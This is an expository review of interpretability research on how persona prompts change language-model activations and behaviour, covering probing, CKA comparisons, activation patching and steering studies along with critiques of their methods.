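A role vector represents a whole character without separating its traits. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) looked for a direction in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B for each Big Five trait. The researchers had the model fill in a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, including Hamlet and Tony Soprano, and explain every answer in character. They used the answers to score each character on the five traits and the explanations to build a description of the character. They then put each description in the system prompt, asked ten general questions, and recorded the activations. Finally, they used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted each trait score.

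A good fit in that regression means very little. Each trait had ten items scored from 1 to 5, so only 41 totals were possible, and Frising and Balcells averaged the activations of all characters with the same total before fitting. Each regression therefore had 8,192 activation components to fit at most 41 data points, so it could match almost any set of scores exactly.

A test on new material shows that the directions are not specific to the wording of the questionnaire. When the model was told to answer in line with a single adjective, the directions cleanly separated adjectives at the high and low ends of each trait, most clearly in the middle and later layers. But the adjective was in the prompt, so a direction that tracked only the vocabulary of personality would also pass this test.

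Frising and Balcells then used the directions to steer the model. In a forced-choice task, the model picked the five statements that fitted it best from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. As the steering strength increased, its picks shifted in steps from introverted to extraverted. Strengths beyond 0.4 in either direction produced gibberish.

Steering depended heavily on how the direction was extracted. Directions fitted to the average activation over the whole input steered the choices most reliably. Those fitted to the last input token did not steer them reliably at all, even though they were the ones that had separated the adjectives so cleanly for the same traits in the same model.

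Steering also stopped working once a persona was in the prompt. When the prompt described an extraverted character, the model kept choosing extraverted statements at every steering strength, including those that had made it choose introverted ones without the description. If the description worked by moving activations along this direction, pushing them back should have weakened its effect. The description may have moved the activations too far for a strength of 0.4 to offset, or it may have acted through other parts of the activations that the direction didn't capture.

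The researchers saw little effect of steering on open-ended answers. This is weaker evidence, because they judged the effect by reading the outputs, and some questions, such as one about the primary colours, leave almost no room for personality. Still, the forced-choice statements are a form of self-report, so the pattern resembles that of trait prompts, which changed self-reports far more than behaviour in the card game.

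### How many layers a persona prompt changes

Researchers use probes and persona vectors to look for a trait they have chosen in advance. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) measured more broadly. It compared the activations of 17 open models, layer by layer, on 100 questions with and without each of 20 system prompts.

Their measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let each row of the matrix $X$ be the activation for one token without the prompt, and each row of $Y$ the activation for the same token with it. After subtracting each column's average,

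$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An equivalent calculation is easier to picture. For each run, make a table of how similar every token's activation is to every other token's, then compare the two tables. CKA is 1 if the tables have the same pattern and 0 if they have nothing in common.

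With one number per token, CKA is the squared correlation. Suppose three tokens have activations of 1, 2 and 3 without the prompt. If the prompt changes them to 1, 3 and 2, CKA falls to 0.25. If it changes them to 11, 12 and 13, CKA stays at 1, because subtracting the averages removes the shift.

CKA can miss the kind of change that persona vectors describe. If a prompt added the same persona vector to every token in a layer, CKA for that layer would stay at 1, however strongly the prompt changed the model's answers.

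Usama and Chang counted a layer as changed if its average CKA fell below 0.95. Across the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, persona prompts changed an average of 50.3% of layers (standard deviation 19.5 percentage points), compared with 4.9% for near-empty prompts such as "Respond to the user." Prompt length doesn't explain the gap, since another group of prompts with slightly more tokens changed only 7.3%. Among larger models, persona prompts changed 81.5% of layers in Llama 3.1 70B and 33% in Qwen 2.5 72B.

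The 50.3% is an average over four prompts, three of which also include instructions on how to write, so it doesn't measure the effect of personality alone. Those three are a Python programmer who must write only code, a Shakespearean actor who must use iambic pentameter, and a kindergarten teacher who must explain things simply. The fourth, a grumpy old man who hates technology, changed 47.8% of layers, so the writing instructions can't explain the whole effect. But Usama and Chang classified plain roles, such as a cardiologist or a physics professor, under subject areas, and those prompts changed only 26.2% of layers.

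The percentage also depends on the cut-off. Over all 20 prompts, the share of layers counted as changed in OLMo-2-7B was 55% with a cut-off of 0.90, 69% with 0.95 and 82% with 0.99, though the ranking of the models stayed much the same. The 0.95 cut-off is about 16 standard deviations below the CKA expected when the prompt does not change, based on the paper's average of 0.997 and standard deviation of 0.003: (0.997 − 0.95)/0.003. The paper gives the distance as about 300 standard deviations. A distance of 16 is still far more than random variation would produce, but it doesn't show that a change starts to matter at 0.95.

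To relate the layer changes to behaviour, Usama and Chang used word overlap to measure how much each model's outputs differed between prompts. Models with more changed layers produced more varied text (rank correlation 0.76). Word overlap can't distinguish a change of character from a change of vocabulary. The correlation also isn't specific to personas, because each model had one score for all 20 prompts.

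Their causal test has a similar problem. They ran each model with and without the prompt, then used activation patching to replace activations from the first run with those from the second, in either the five layers that differed most between the runs or the five that differed least. They did this on ten coding requests and counted the lines of output that looked like code. In 16 of the 17 models, patching the layers that differed most changed this count more. That result is close to guaranteed, because replacing activations with nearly identical ones won't do much. The test shows that the changes in those layers can affect how much code the model writes, but it doesn't show that they carry a persona.

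A probe in the same paper identified the category of the system prompt with an average accuracy of 97.8%, and at least 85% at every layer, including those where CKA had barely changed. Usama and Chang conclude that models encode a prompt at every layer but reorganise their computation only at some. A uniform shift in the activations would produce much the same results, since a probe can detect a shift that leaves CKA unchanged. The data also included only 19 prompts, so unless the probe was tested on prompts absent from its training, it could have succeeded by recognising individual prompts.

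### A scholar of 1500

A truth probe is trained to tell true statements from false ones. It offers an unusually clear test of whether a model uses the information that can be read from inside it, because a model playing someone from the past should call some falsehoods true. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models agreed with 41–89% of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3–6% without the persona. The truth probes also scored these falsehoods as more true when the models used the persona.

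The persona's effect on the answers seems to depend little on what the model represents as true. When Ghosh removed the truth directions from the activations, the effect fell by only 0–13%. If the persona had raised the share of false statements the model affirmed from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in that increase would leave the share at about 57%.

A second probe's reading, taken at the position where the model gives its answer, had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answer, but the probe's direction accounted for only 1–18% of the effect. The reading and the answer could correlate this closely because the persona changed both. Results were similar when the models wrote full sentences.

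This is a LessWrong post, and Ghosh is more confident about the effect than about the mechanism. The probes were all linear, so they might miss other forms in which the model represents truth. The model might also keep other copies of the same information that still work after the removal. The experiment is fairly strong evidence that the answer doesn't depend mainly on the particular directions the probes found.

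This is compatible with the small change in truth scores that Sturgeon and colleagues found in models playing historical figures. Their system prompts got the model to identify as the character every time. Claims that the character would have believed scored higher than other falsehoods mainly because the persona lowered their scores less. If the model's answers depend on its truth scores, it is hard to explain how it could adopt a character so fully when those scores changed so little.

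The probe's truth scores did, however, correlate with whether models defended false claims. Sturgeon and colleagues also fine-tuned models to play the characters, had them assert the characters' false beliefs, and then challenged them by saying that many experts disagreed. The models stood by these claims only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims that the character would also have believed. They defended false claims more often when the truth score was higher, about 27% of the time at one standard deviation above the average score and 7% at one standard deviation below. Truth scores may therefore have more to do with whether a model defends a claim than with whether it makes one. This is again a correlation, and only removing the direction would test whether it affects the model's behaviour.

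Sturgeon and colleagues used a separate probe to tell falsehoods that the character would endorse from those they would reject. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003), so the model seems to represent what the character would say separately from what is true. The scholar's answers could plausibly depend on this endorsement direction, but the truth direction also seemed a plausible candidate until Ghosh removed it.

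Other directions do control what a persona chooses. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) steered a model under six personas, using a direction that tracked the default Assistant's preferences between tasks. Pushing one task up along this direction and the other down moved the probability of choosing the first from about 0.05 to 0.95, averaged over the personas. In open-ended replies, the same direction appeared to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian. The direction may therefore track how closely the model follows its persona prompt rather than what the persona prefers.

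## Changing the model's internal state to test what carries the persona

A researcher who suspects that some internal state carries a persona can change that state, let the model finish its computation and see whether the answer changes. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another, while steering adds a chosen direction to the activations. With either method, the researcher can measure the effect by comparing token probabilities before and after the change.

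### Activation patching

In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) use an example about two landmarks to teach patching to beginners. A model completes a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and one about the Colosseum with "Rome". Copying a single activation, at "Tower" in layer 20, from the first sentence into the second changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

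The same procedure works for a persona. Suppose that "You are tall" leaves the probability of "Yes" to the party question at 0.60, while "You are shy" lowers it to 0.20. The researcher runs the model three times:

1. Run the model with "You are shy" and save its activations.
2. Run it with "You are tall" and record the probability of "Yes".
3. Run it with "You are tall" again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. The later layers then work from the copied activation.

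If "Yes" has a probability of 0.40 in the third run, the copied activation has moved the answer part of the way from tall to shy. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express this as a share. With $z$ for the log-odds of "Yes",

$$\text{share} = \frac{z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{tall}}}{z_{\text{shy}} - z_{\text{tall}}} = \frac{-0.81}{-1.79} = 0.45$$

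A share of 0 means the copy had no effect, and 1 means it reproduced the persona's whole effect. Repeating the third run for other layers and positions shows where the persona's influence passes through the model. Zhang and Nanda prefer this measure to a difference in probabilities, which can miss parts of the model that lower the probability of an answer when it is already near 0.

Two points on the map have a share of 1 for every persona in any model. Copying the vector for "shy" before the first layer is equivalent to changing the word in the prompt, and copying the vector at the final position after the last layer replaces everything that determines the next token. High shares near these two points are therefore little help in explaining how a persona works.

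Copying an activation from the shy run into the tall run tests whether it is sufficient to produce the shy answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the shy answer depends on the shy run's activation. Usama and Chang ran this kind of test by putting activations from runs without a system prompt into runs with one.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why the two tests can disagree. Suppose two attention heads carry the influence of "shy" and either is enough to lower the probability of "Yes". Copying one head's output into the tall run lowers "Yes", but overwriting one head in the shy run changes nothing, because the other head still lowers it. If the model needs both heads to lower "Yes", copying only one into the tall run has no effect, while overwriting either one in the shy run raises "Yes".

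Patching can only trace what differs between the two prompts. Comparing "shy" with "outgoing" may reveal components that distinguish these traits, but it will miss components that only detect that the prompt describes a personality.

### One word before an exam question

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) used persona prompts that differed by one word, such as "You are a good student" and "You are a bad student". The researchers tried 16 words: four positive, four negative, four for race or nationality and four for colours, such as "White" and "Brown". Each prompt gave the persona, then one of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and ended with "The best answer is". The researchers could then read the model's answer from the next-token probabilities of the letters A to D. They mainly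 used a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters and repeated part of the work on models with 1.5 and 3 billion.

The personas had a tiny effect. On average, the negative students gave the right answer a probability 0.0027 lower than the positive students did (about a quarter of a percentage point). With so many questions, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (t = 11.7), but few users would notice it.

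The good and bad students were almost equally accurate. Both were right on 6,834 questions and both were wrong on 6,691. Only the good student was right on 272, and only the bad student on 245. Chance could easily produce that gap of 27 questions (a sign test gives p ≈ 0.25).

Similarity in meaning is also a poor predictor of how many answers change when one word replaces another. Replacing "good" with "sharp" changed whether the model was right on 143 questions, compared with 517 when "bad" replaced "good". But replacing "dumb" with "bad" changed it on 492, even though both words are negative.

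For patching, Poonia and Jain chose ten pairs of personas. From each pair they kept only the questions that the first persona got right and the second got wrong, such as the 272 above. They then copied activations from the first persona's run into the second's and measured how far the right answer recovered:

$$\Delta_r = \big[l_{\text{correct}}(P) - l_{\text{correct}}(C)\big] - \big[\mu(l_{ABCD}(P)) - \mu(l_{ABCD}(C))\big]$$

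Here $l$ is a logit, $P$ is the patched run, $C$ is the second persona's run before patching, and $\mu$ is the average logit over the four letters. Subtracting the change in the average removes any shift shared by all four logits, which would not affect the choice between letters. If patching raises the right letter's logit by 0.5 and lowers each of the others by 0.1, the average rises by 0.05 and $\Delta_r$ is 0.45.

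MLP layers 1–3 and attention layers 9–11 had the largest effects across all ten pairs. In the first MLP layer, copying the output only at the persona word had almost the same effect as copying it at every position. The early MLPs added nothing directly to the answer's logits, so their influence had to pass through later layers.

The researchers also found that some individual attention heads attended strongly to words for race. When they copied early MLP outputs from a "good" run into an "Asian" run, these heads attended much less to the persona word. They conclude that the early MLPs turn the word into a richer representation, which the middle attention layers then use to shape the answer.

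This route is plausible, but changing any word might produce much of the same pattern. The two prompts first differ at the persona word, so early layers at that position must carry the difference. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP layer in GPT-2 strongly affects the output whatever the task. The result for the middle attention layers is more informative because attention must carry the word's influence to later positions at some layer, and the experiment suggests which ones. Patching between a "tall" and a "left-handed" student would have shown whether these layers respond differently to personas than to other descriptions.

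The choice of questions further limits the conclusions. The first persona was right and the second wrong on every selected question, so copying activations from the first was likely to help. Poonia and Jain found that activations from the "helpful assistant" run improved the Asian student's answers, and they interpret this as evidence that the patched components introduce bias. But the assistant alone was right on 262 questions, and the Asian student alone was right on 227. The same test on those 227 would probably have made the assistant's components look biased. On many of the selected questions, the model may have given two answers nearly equal probability, so almost any change of wording could have changed its answer.

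The experiment shows that, in small models, changing the output of these layers is enough to move some answers from one persona's choice towards the other's. It doesn't show that the layers contain a general representation of a bad student, or that the answers depend on those layers alone.

### Cues about the user

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied how users' implicit cues about their identity affect the films a model recommends. The model has no assigned persona, but they trace an identity cue from the activations to a written reply, and their methods could be applied to personas.

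The researchers used GPT-4o to write matched conversations for 50 scenarios. In one version, the user included a cue in every turn, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or the slang "no cap", without naming a group. The cues pointed to nine groups defined by race, gender or age. In the neutral version, ordinary remarks replaced the cues. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. The researchers tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

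They measured the change in recommendations both by the distance in meaning between the films' plot summaries and by the share of the five films associated with the group the cue suggested. Cues for a Black user or a child changed the recommendations in all five models, while cues for a White user changed them in none.

To find the layers involved, Yan and colleagues copied the activation at the final position from the cued run into the neutral run, one layer at a time. They compared the next-token distributions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

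$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\text{patched},\, \text{cued})}{D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\text{neutral},\, \text{cued}) + 0.005}$$

They set negative scores to 0. The 0.005 keeps the score stable when the cue barely changes the distribution. Before averaging, they dropped the 40% of conversations with the smallest differences. They kept the ten highest-scoring layers for each model and group.

The score can overstate the share of the effect that a layer carries, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference between the patched and target probabilities. Halving that difference removes about three-quarters of the divergence. In the party example, the patch that moved "Yes" from 0.60 to 0.40, with 0.20 as the target, would score 0.74, although it covered only half the distance in probability and 45% in log-odds.

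Late layers should score highly even if they hold nothing about the user's identity, because the activation at the final position determines the next token more directly in later layers. The method may therefore pick out layers just because they hold the upcoming answer.

The researchers then measured the size of the internal change by taking the difference between the cued and neutral activations in the chosen layers and dividing its length by that of the activation for the film request alone. This figure often correlated with the change in recommendations across conversations. The correlation with the plot measure reached 0.87 for Asian cues in Llama-3-8B. For Black cues it ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across the five models, and for White cues, which had little effect on the films recommended, it was never above 0.34.

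The correlation of 0.87 is the highest of 45 on this measure, so it is a best case. It also doesn't show whether the internal change causes the new recommendations. Some cues may have more to do with films than others, which would increase both the internal change and the change in recommendations.

### When two cues combine

Real users reveal several things about themselves at once, and many persona prompts combine several attributes. Yan and colleagues tested pairs of attributes by writing four-turn conversations with, for example, two cues about race and two about gender. They compared each conversation with two versions that each kept only one kind of cue.

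Let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the internal changes caused by each kind of cue alone, and $v_{AB}$ the change caused by both. The researchers looked for the weights that gave the best fit to

$$v_{AB} \approx \alpha\, v_A + \beta\, v_B$$

The internal changes came fairly close to adding up. If they had added up exactly, both weights would be 1. For race and gender in Llama-3-8B, the weights averaged 0.84 and 0.80. The fit score is 1 minus the ratio of the unexplained part's length to the length of $v_{AB}$. Across models and pairs of cues, it averaged 0.65 using both changes and 0.44 using the better of the two alone.

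This addition may have little to do with abstract identities. The combined conversation contained the same remarks as the two single-cue versions, so their activations would share traces of the same words and topics. When $v_A$ and $v_B$ came from a different conversation about the same groups, the fit dropped to 0.095, so most of the signal was specific to the conversation.

The effects of the two kinds of cue on recommendations seemed less additive. In the three models tested for this, the change in plot summaries with both kinds of cue was 28–38% smaller than the sum of the changes with each kind alone. The measure could produce this shortfall even if the cues didn't interact, so the result doesn't show that the model partly ignores one identity when it learns another.

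Almost any rewording of a conversation will change a few of the films. Suppose rewording alone produces a distance of 0.2 and each kind of cue adds 0.1. Each cue on its own then gives a distance of 0.3, and both together give 0.4. This is a third less than 0.6, the sum of the separate distances, even though the cues' own effects add perfectly, because the sum includes the effect of rewording twice.

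A stricter test by the same researchers fits this explanation. They counted the films associated with each kind of identity and subtracted the neutral conversation's count, which removes the double counting. Only 3 of 180 comparisons differed significantly from simple addition.

Some combinations of cues did interact in some models. In Llama-3-8B, replacing White cues with Black ones raised the share of films associated with race by 0.26 when the other cues suggested a woman, but by 0.10 when they suggested a man. Such interactions were rare, and 12 of 405 comparisons were significant. Researchers therefore need to measure the effect of a persona prompt such as "shy and elderly" directly, because they can't safely predict it by adding the separate effects of "shy" and "elderly", even with a fixed reduction.

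### Removing the direction of a cue

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the recommendations depend on the internal change. They averaged the change for one kind of cue over many conversations, removed its overlap with the other kind, and scaled the result to a direction $v$ of length 1. While the model wrote its recommendations, they altered the activations in a few layers:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(v\cdot h)\,v$$

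Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the intervention. A strength of 1 removes the component along $v$ exactly. Larger values reverse the component's sign, so a strength of 5 turns a component of 1 into −4.

Exact removal gives the clearest evidence. In Qwen3-8B, with cues for race and age, removing the race direction lowered the share of films associated with race by 0.059, or about 0.3 of a film in each list of five. Removing a random direction, with a change of the same size, raised it by 0.009. The race direction therefore contributed to the recommendations, although most of the list stayed the same.

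The larger effects in the paper come from interventions stronger than exact removal. With the best strength for each of 18 combinations of model and cues, the share of targeted films fell significantly in seven, and in three of those the films associated with the other cue were unaffected. The largest drop was 0.169, for films associated with gender in Mistral-7B. With exact removal, this drop was 0.009 and not significant, and only three of the 18 shares fell significantly. Strong interventions can change the films by pushing the activations the opposite way, so their effects are weaker evidence that the model normally relies on that direction than effects from exact removal.

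Even where removing the direction works, the direction may represent a topic. A user who mentions Kwanzaa might receive films about Black culture because of the conversation's topic, even if the model infers nothing about the user's race. Yan and colleagues say that their design can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Steering

In the version of steering used by Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, the change at each chosen layer is

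$$h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma\,\hat v$$

where $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length 1, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the model's activations along it, and $\alpha$ is the dose. If activations normally vary along the direction with a standard deviation of 2, a dose of 1 adds 2. This scaling makes doses roughly comparable across layers and models.

*The Personality Illusion* found that trait prompts change self-reports far more than behaviour, but a model might interpret a prompt differently when it fills in a questionnaire than when it performs a task. Steering is useful for comparing self-reports with behaviour because the researcher can add the same direction at the same strength in both settings.

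A successful result shows that moving activations along a direction can change the model's behaviour, but not that a persona prompt works by the same mechanism.

### Risk-taking in questionnaires and games

Kocielnik and colleagues applied steering to risk-taking in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two games. The first was the 32-card game from *The Personality Illusion*, played with varying stakes and numbers of bad cards. In the second, the model earns money each time it pumps a balloon but loses it all if the balloon bursts.

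The readout for the card game was the log-odds of turning over more than half the cards:

$$\log P(k > 16) - \log P(k \le 16)$$

where $k$ is the number of cards. The balloon game had an equivalent readout. For self-reports, the researchers compared the probabilities of high and low ratings on two questionnaires. One was a Big Five questionnaire, scored for the profile typical of people who take risks. The other, DOSPERT, asks directly about risky activities, such as betting a day's income at the horse races.

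They built directions in nine ways, which fall into three broad groups:

- **Trait descriptions:** contrasts such as a person who "seeks thrills and adventure" and one who avoids them, or broad Big Five profiles that don't mention risk.
- **Task instructions:** contrasts such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible" and an instruction to be extremely cautious.
- **The model's own choices:** the difference between activations for game set-ups in which the model would take more risk and those in which it would take less, with no description at all.

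The researchers measured each direction's effect as the difference between steering forwards and backwards. As a control, they also steered each model with eight random directions. They counted an effect only if it went the intended way and was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of the random directions. Each cell in the table shows one method tested in one model on one game or questionnaire.

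| Source of the direction | Behavioural cells that beat the random control | Self-report cells that beat the random control |
|---|---|---|
| Trait descriptions | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | Few (median effect within the random range) |

The trait directions made models describe themselves as risk-takers but did not reliably make them take more risks. Raising the dose from 0.5 to 8 did not change this pattern, and the directions' average effect on behaviour stayed between 0 and 1.3 standard deviations of the random control.

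The directions from the model's own choices had a median behavioural effect of 42 of these standard deviations. This large effect is less surprising because the researchers sorted the set-ups by the model's expected number of cards or pumps, then tested whether the resulting direction changed that same number. Such a direction could represent a large answer in one particular game rather than a taste for risk. Consistent with this, only 7% of the effect carried over from one game to the other.

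The balloon results also deserve less weight than the card results. The model put about 98% of its probability on valid numerical answers in the card game, but only 4% in the balloon game. The balloon readout therefore rescales a small and perhaps unusual part of what the model might say.

### The lexical control

Task instructions seemed to affect both self-reports and behaviour, which would fit a single internal disposition towards risk. But the instruction "Flip as many cards as possible" is also a request for a large number. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve further directions to capture such surface features. One came from contrasting "Always turn over many cards" with "Always turn over few cards", another from sentences about counting 47 books or 2 books, and others from rating formats and agreement with questionnaire items.

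The quantity cue had a large effect by itself. Steering with the "many cards" direction changed the card game's log-odds by 2.9, compared with 1.9 for the direction built from the instruction to take maximum risks.

The researchers then removed the components along all twelve directions from each task-instruction direction and steered the model with what was left. Only 32% of the behavioural effect remained (95% interval 18–47%), and the average remaining effect did not exceed the random control at any dose. By comparison, the directions from the model's own choices kept 74% of their behavioural effect, and all the directions that affected self-reports kept about 65% of their effect on self-reports.

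The control shows that the instructions changed the games mainly through cues about quantity. It doesn't quite show that risk was irrelevant, because players take risks in this game by turning over many cards. The researchers acknowledge that removing "many cards" may remove part of a real policy along with the wording.

### Separate directions for words and actions

The directions that changed behaviour were almost perpendicular to those that changed self-reports. Unrelated directions are normally almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012.

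A small overlap can still matter. In one test, removing a component that made up 5% of a task-instruction direction's length cut the direction's effect by 59%. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore tested whether the self-report and behavioural directions were separate by removing the former from the latter. The directions from the model's own choices kept 92% of their behavioural effect.

They also combined a direction that changes behaviour with one that changes self-reports, then reversed the sign of the self-report part. In 69–89% of these combinations, depending on the model, self-reported risk and risk in the games moved in opposite directions, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while turning over more cards.

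Separate directions can still depend on shared processing later in the model. Steering lost much more of its effect when the researchers removed whole groups of directions from the activations throughout the run than when they removed them from the steering vector alone. Removing the twelve surface directions from the activations stopped steering from changing self-reports, whereas removing twelve random directions left its effect almost intact. But removing the surface directions also changed the answers of unsteered models, so it may have disrupted the model's ability to give ratings.

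### Steering compared with the same text as a prompt

The 0-out-of-40 result applies to steering with trait directions, and trait prompts can have larger effects. Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models the texts used to derive the trait and task-instruction directions as system prompts. At the standard dose, the prompts had a median effect 11 times as large as that of steering.

Steering fell furthest short of the prompt on behaviour. At the highest dose, steering with the thrill-seeking direction had 21% of the prompt's effect on self-reports but only 7% of its effect on the games, so the prompt must have influenced the games mostly through something this direction didn't capture.

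Trait prompts still changed self-reports more than behaviour. The researchers divided the shift in behaviour by the combined size of the shifts in behaviour and self-report, so equal shifts would give 0.5. The median for trait prompts was 0.15. Games and questionnaires use different scales, so this isn't a precise comparison of the two, but it agrees with the earlier finding from prompts.

These experiments show that one direction is enough to change what a model says about risk, and a different one is enough to change what it chooses in a game. This is evidence against the idea that the trait directions found here carry a single disposition behind both. The experiments don't show which internal states normally carry the effect of a personality prompt. A more direct test would put the thrill-seeking description in the prompt, remove the self-report and behavioural directions one at a time,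 and measure how far the questionnaire answers and card choices return to the neutral baseline.

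## Why the evidence does not identify a single mechanism

To claim a mechanism for the effect of "You are shy", researchers need four results:

1. They have located an internal cause, such as a direction in the activations of particular layers.
2. Inserting it without the prompt reproduces the prompt's shift.
3. Removing it while the prompt is present abolishes the shift.
4. Both interventions also work on prompts and tasks that played no part in finding it.

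*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, adds that a mechanism should explain both what information a model represents and how the model transforms and combines it. Even finding a direction that met all four conditions would not explain how the model gets from the word "shy" to that direction, or from that direction to "No".

### Two models with the same answers

Suppose that model A computes one introversion variable $s$, which is 1 after "You are shy" and 0 without it, and uses it for every answer. Model B has separate rules for questionnaires and for conversation, with a variable for each, $s_1$ and $s_2$. Let $z_{\text{party}}$ be the log-odds of "Yes" to the party question, and $z_{\text{club}}$ the log-odds of advising a lonely user to join a club:

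$$\text{A:}\quad z_{\text{party}} = 0.41 - 1.79\,s, \qquad z_{\text{club}} = -1.20\,s$$
$$\text{B:}\quad z_{\text{party}} = 0.41 - 1.79\,s_1, \qquad z_{\text{club}} = -1.20\,s_2$$

If every prompt tested so far sets $s_1$ and $s_2$ to the same value, the two models give identical probabilities on those prompts, so no measurement of these probabilities, however precise, can tell the models apart.

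A new prompt might distinguish model A from model B. If "You rehearse phone calls before making them" lowers the probability of "Yes" to the party question but leaves the advice about clubs unchanged, model A can't explain the result, because in that model both answers depend on $s$. But if both answers shift, model B remains possible, because its two rules may respond to the prompt in the same way.

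An intervention would better distinguish between possible mechanisms. For example, a researcher could find the variable in the model that drives its questionnaire answers and set it to 0, while leaving "You are shy" in the prompt.

| Model and answer | No persona | "You are shy" | "You are shy", variable set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, "Yes" to the party | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| A, advises joining a club | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
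| B, "Yes" to the party | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| B, advises joining a club | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

A researcher who checked only questionnaires would find that both models met the first three conditions. The models differ only on the fourth. Kocielnik and colleagues found separate directions for self-reported risk and for choices in games, which looks more like model B.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to use two separate rules, copying an answer from the prompt after one cue and recalling a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, removing components confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the network, and the researchers' usual tests also detected the difference. Interventions can therefore reveal separate rules, at least in small models where the division is clean.

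### How patching results depend on the method

The results of activation patching depend on how the researcher creates the comparison run. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 XL on factual questions, creating this run either by replacing a landmark's name with another or by adding strong random noise to the vectors for the name. Restoring the original MLP outputs had a clear peak effect around layer 16 with noise, but a much weaker peak with a replacement name. Across their settings, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as replacement did.

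The methods also gave different results for individual attention heads. In a task where GPT-2 Small has to name the person who receives something, adding noise made one head seem to harm the answer, although earlier work had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the network inputs unlike any it normally processes, and they recommend replacing words instead. In a persona experiment, this is a reason to replace "shy" with "tall" rather than add noise to it.

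The choice of measure also affects which heads are identified. With replacement words, the difference in logits identified both heads known to lower the correct answer's score in this task, while the change in probability identified only one.

Even careful patching may reveal a pattern that is not specific to personas. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) patched four models as they read short Python programs. Some programs had a small change that made a comment or function name contradict the code, such as "odd" in place of "even". The change influenced the models' answers through the altered words in early layers, a few intermediate tokens in middle layers and tokens near the answer in late layers. Poonia and Jain found a similar pattern for persona words.

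### Compensation after removal

The effect of removing a component can understate its normal contribution, because other components may compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer, another layer made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found partial compensation for many individual attention heads in later layers.

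*Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39% of the compensation in the GPT-2 Small naming task to two heads. These heads normally lower the score of a name that earlier heads are promoting. Disabling the earlier heads left these two with less to suppress, so the name's score fell by less than expected.

Suppose one head contributes −1.2 of the shy prompt's −1.79 shift in log-odds. If a researcher disables it and other heads then contribute an extra −0.8, the log-odds of "Yes" rise by only 0.4. Judging by this removal test, the researcher would attribute 22% of the persona's effect to the head, although it directly supplied 67%. The small effect Ghosh found when removing truth directions could therefore understate how much the models use them.

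### Dormant pathways

Interventions can also make an irrelevant direction look important. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) cites a warning by Makelov and colleagues that an intervention may activate a pathway that is normally dormant.

An invented example shows how completely this can mislead. Suppose that one component of the activation, $u$, is 2 after "You are shy" and 0 after "You are tall", but no later layer uses it. Another component, $w$, is 0 after both prompts, though later layers would respond if it changed. The persona's real effect runs through a third component, $r$, which is 1 for shy and 0 for tall:

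$$z = 0.41 - 1.79\,w - 1.79\,r$$

The researcher tests the direction halfway between $u$ and $w$. Copying the shy run's value along this direction into the tall run changes $(u, w)$ from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The probability of "Yes" falls from 0.60 to 0.20, the same fall the persona causes. Copying the tall run's value into the shy run changes $(u, w)$ from (2, 0) to (1, −1) and returns the probability to 0.60. The direction passes both the insertion test and the removal test perfectly, even though the persona does not change the answer through this direction.

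The researcher could find the error by patching the two components separately. Copying $u$ has no effect because later layers do not use it, and copying $w$ has no effect because it is the same in both runs. The researcher could also notice that neither prompt normally sets $w$ to 1 or −1.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that can produce a particular behaviour. A model can have several circuits for the same task, although researchers often treat the one they find as the only one. Méloux and colleagues tested this assumption on a network trained to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three units, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed the function perfectly, with an average of 536 valid interpretations each as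 a sequence of logical steps.

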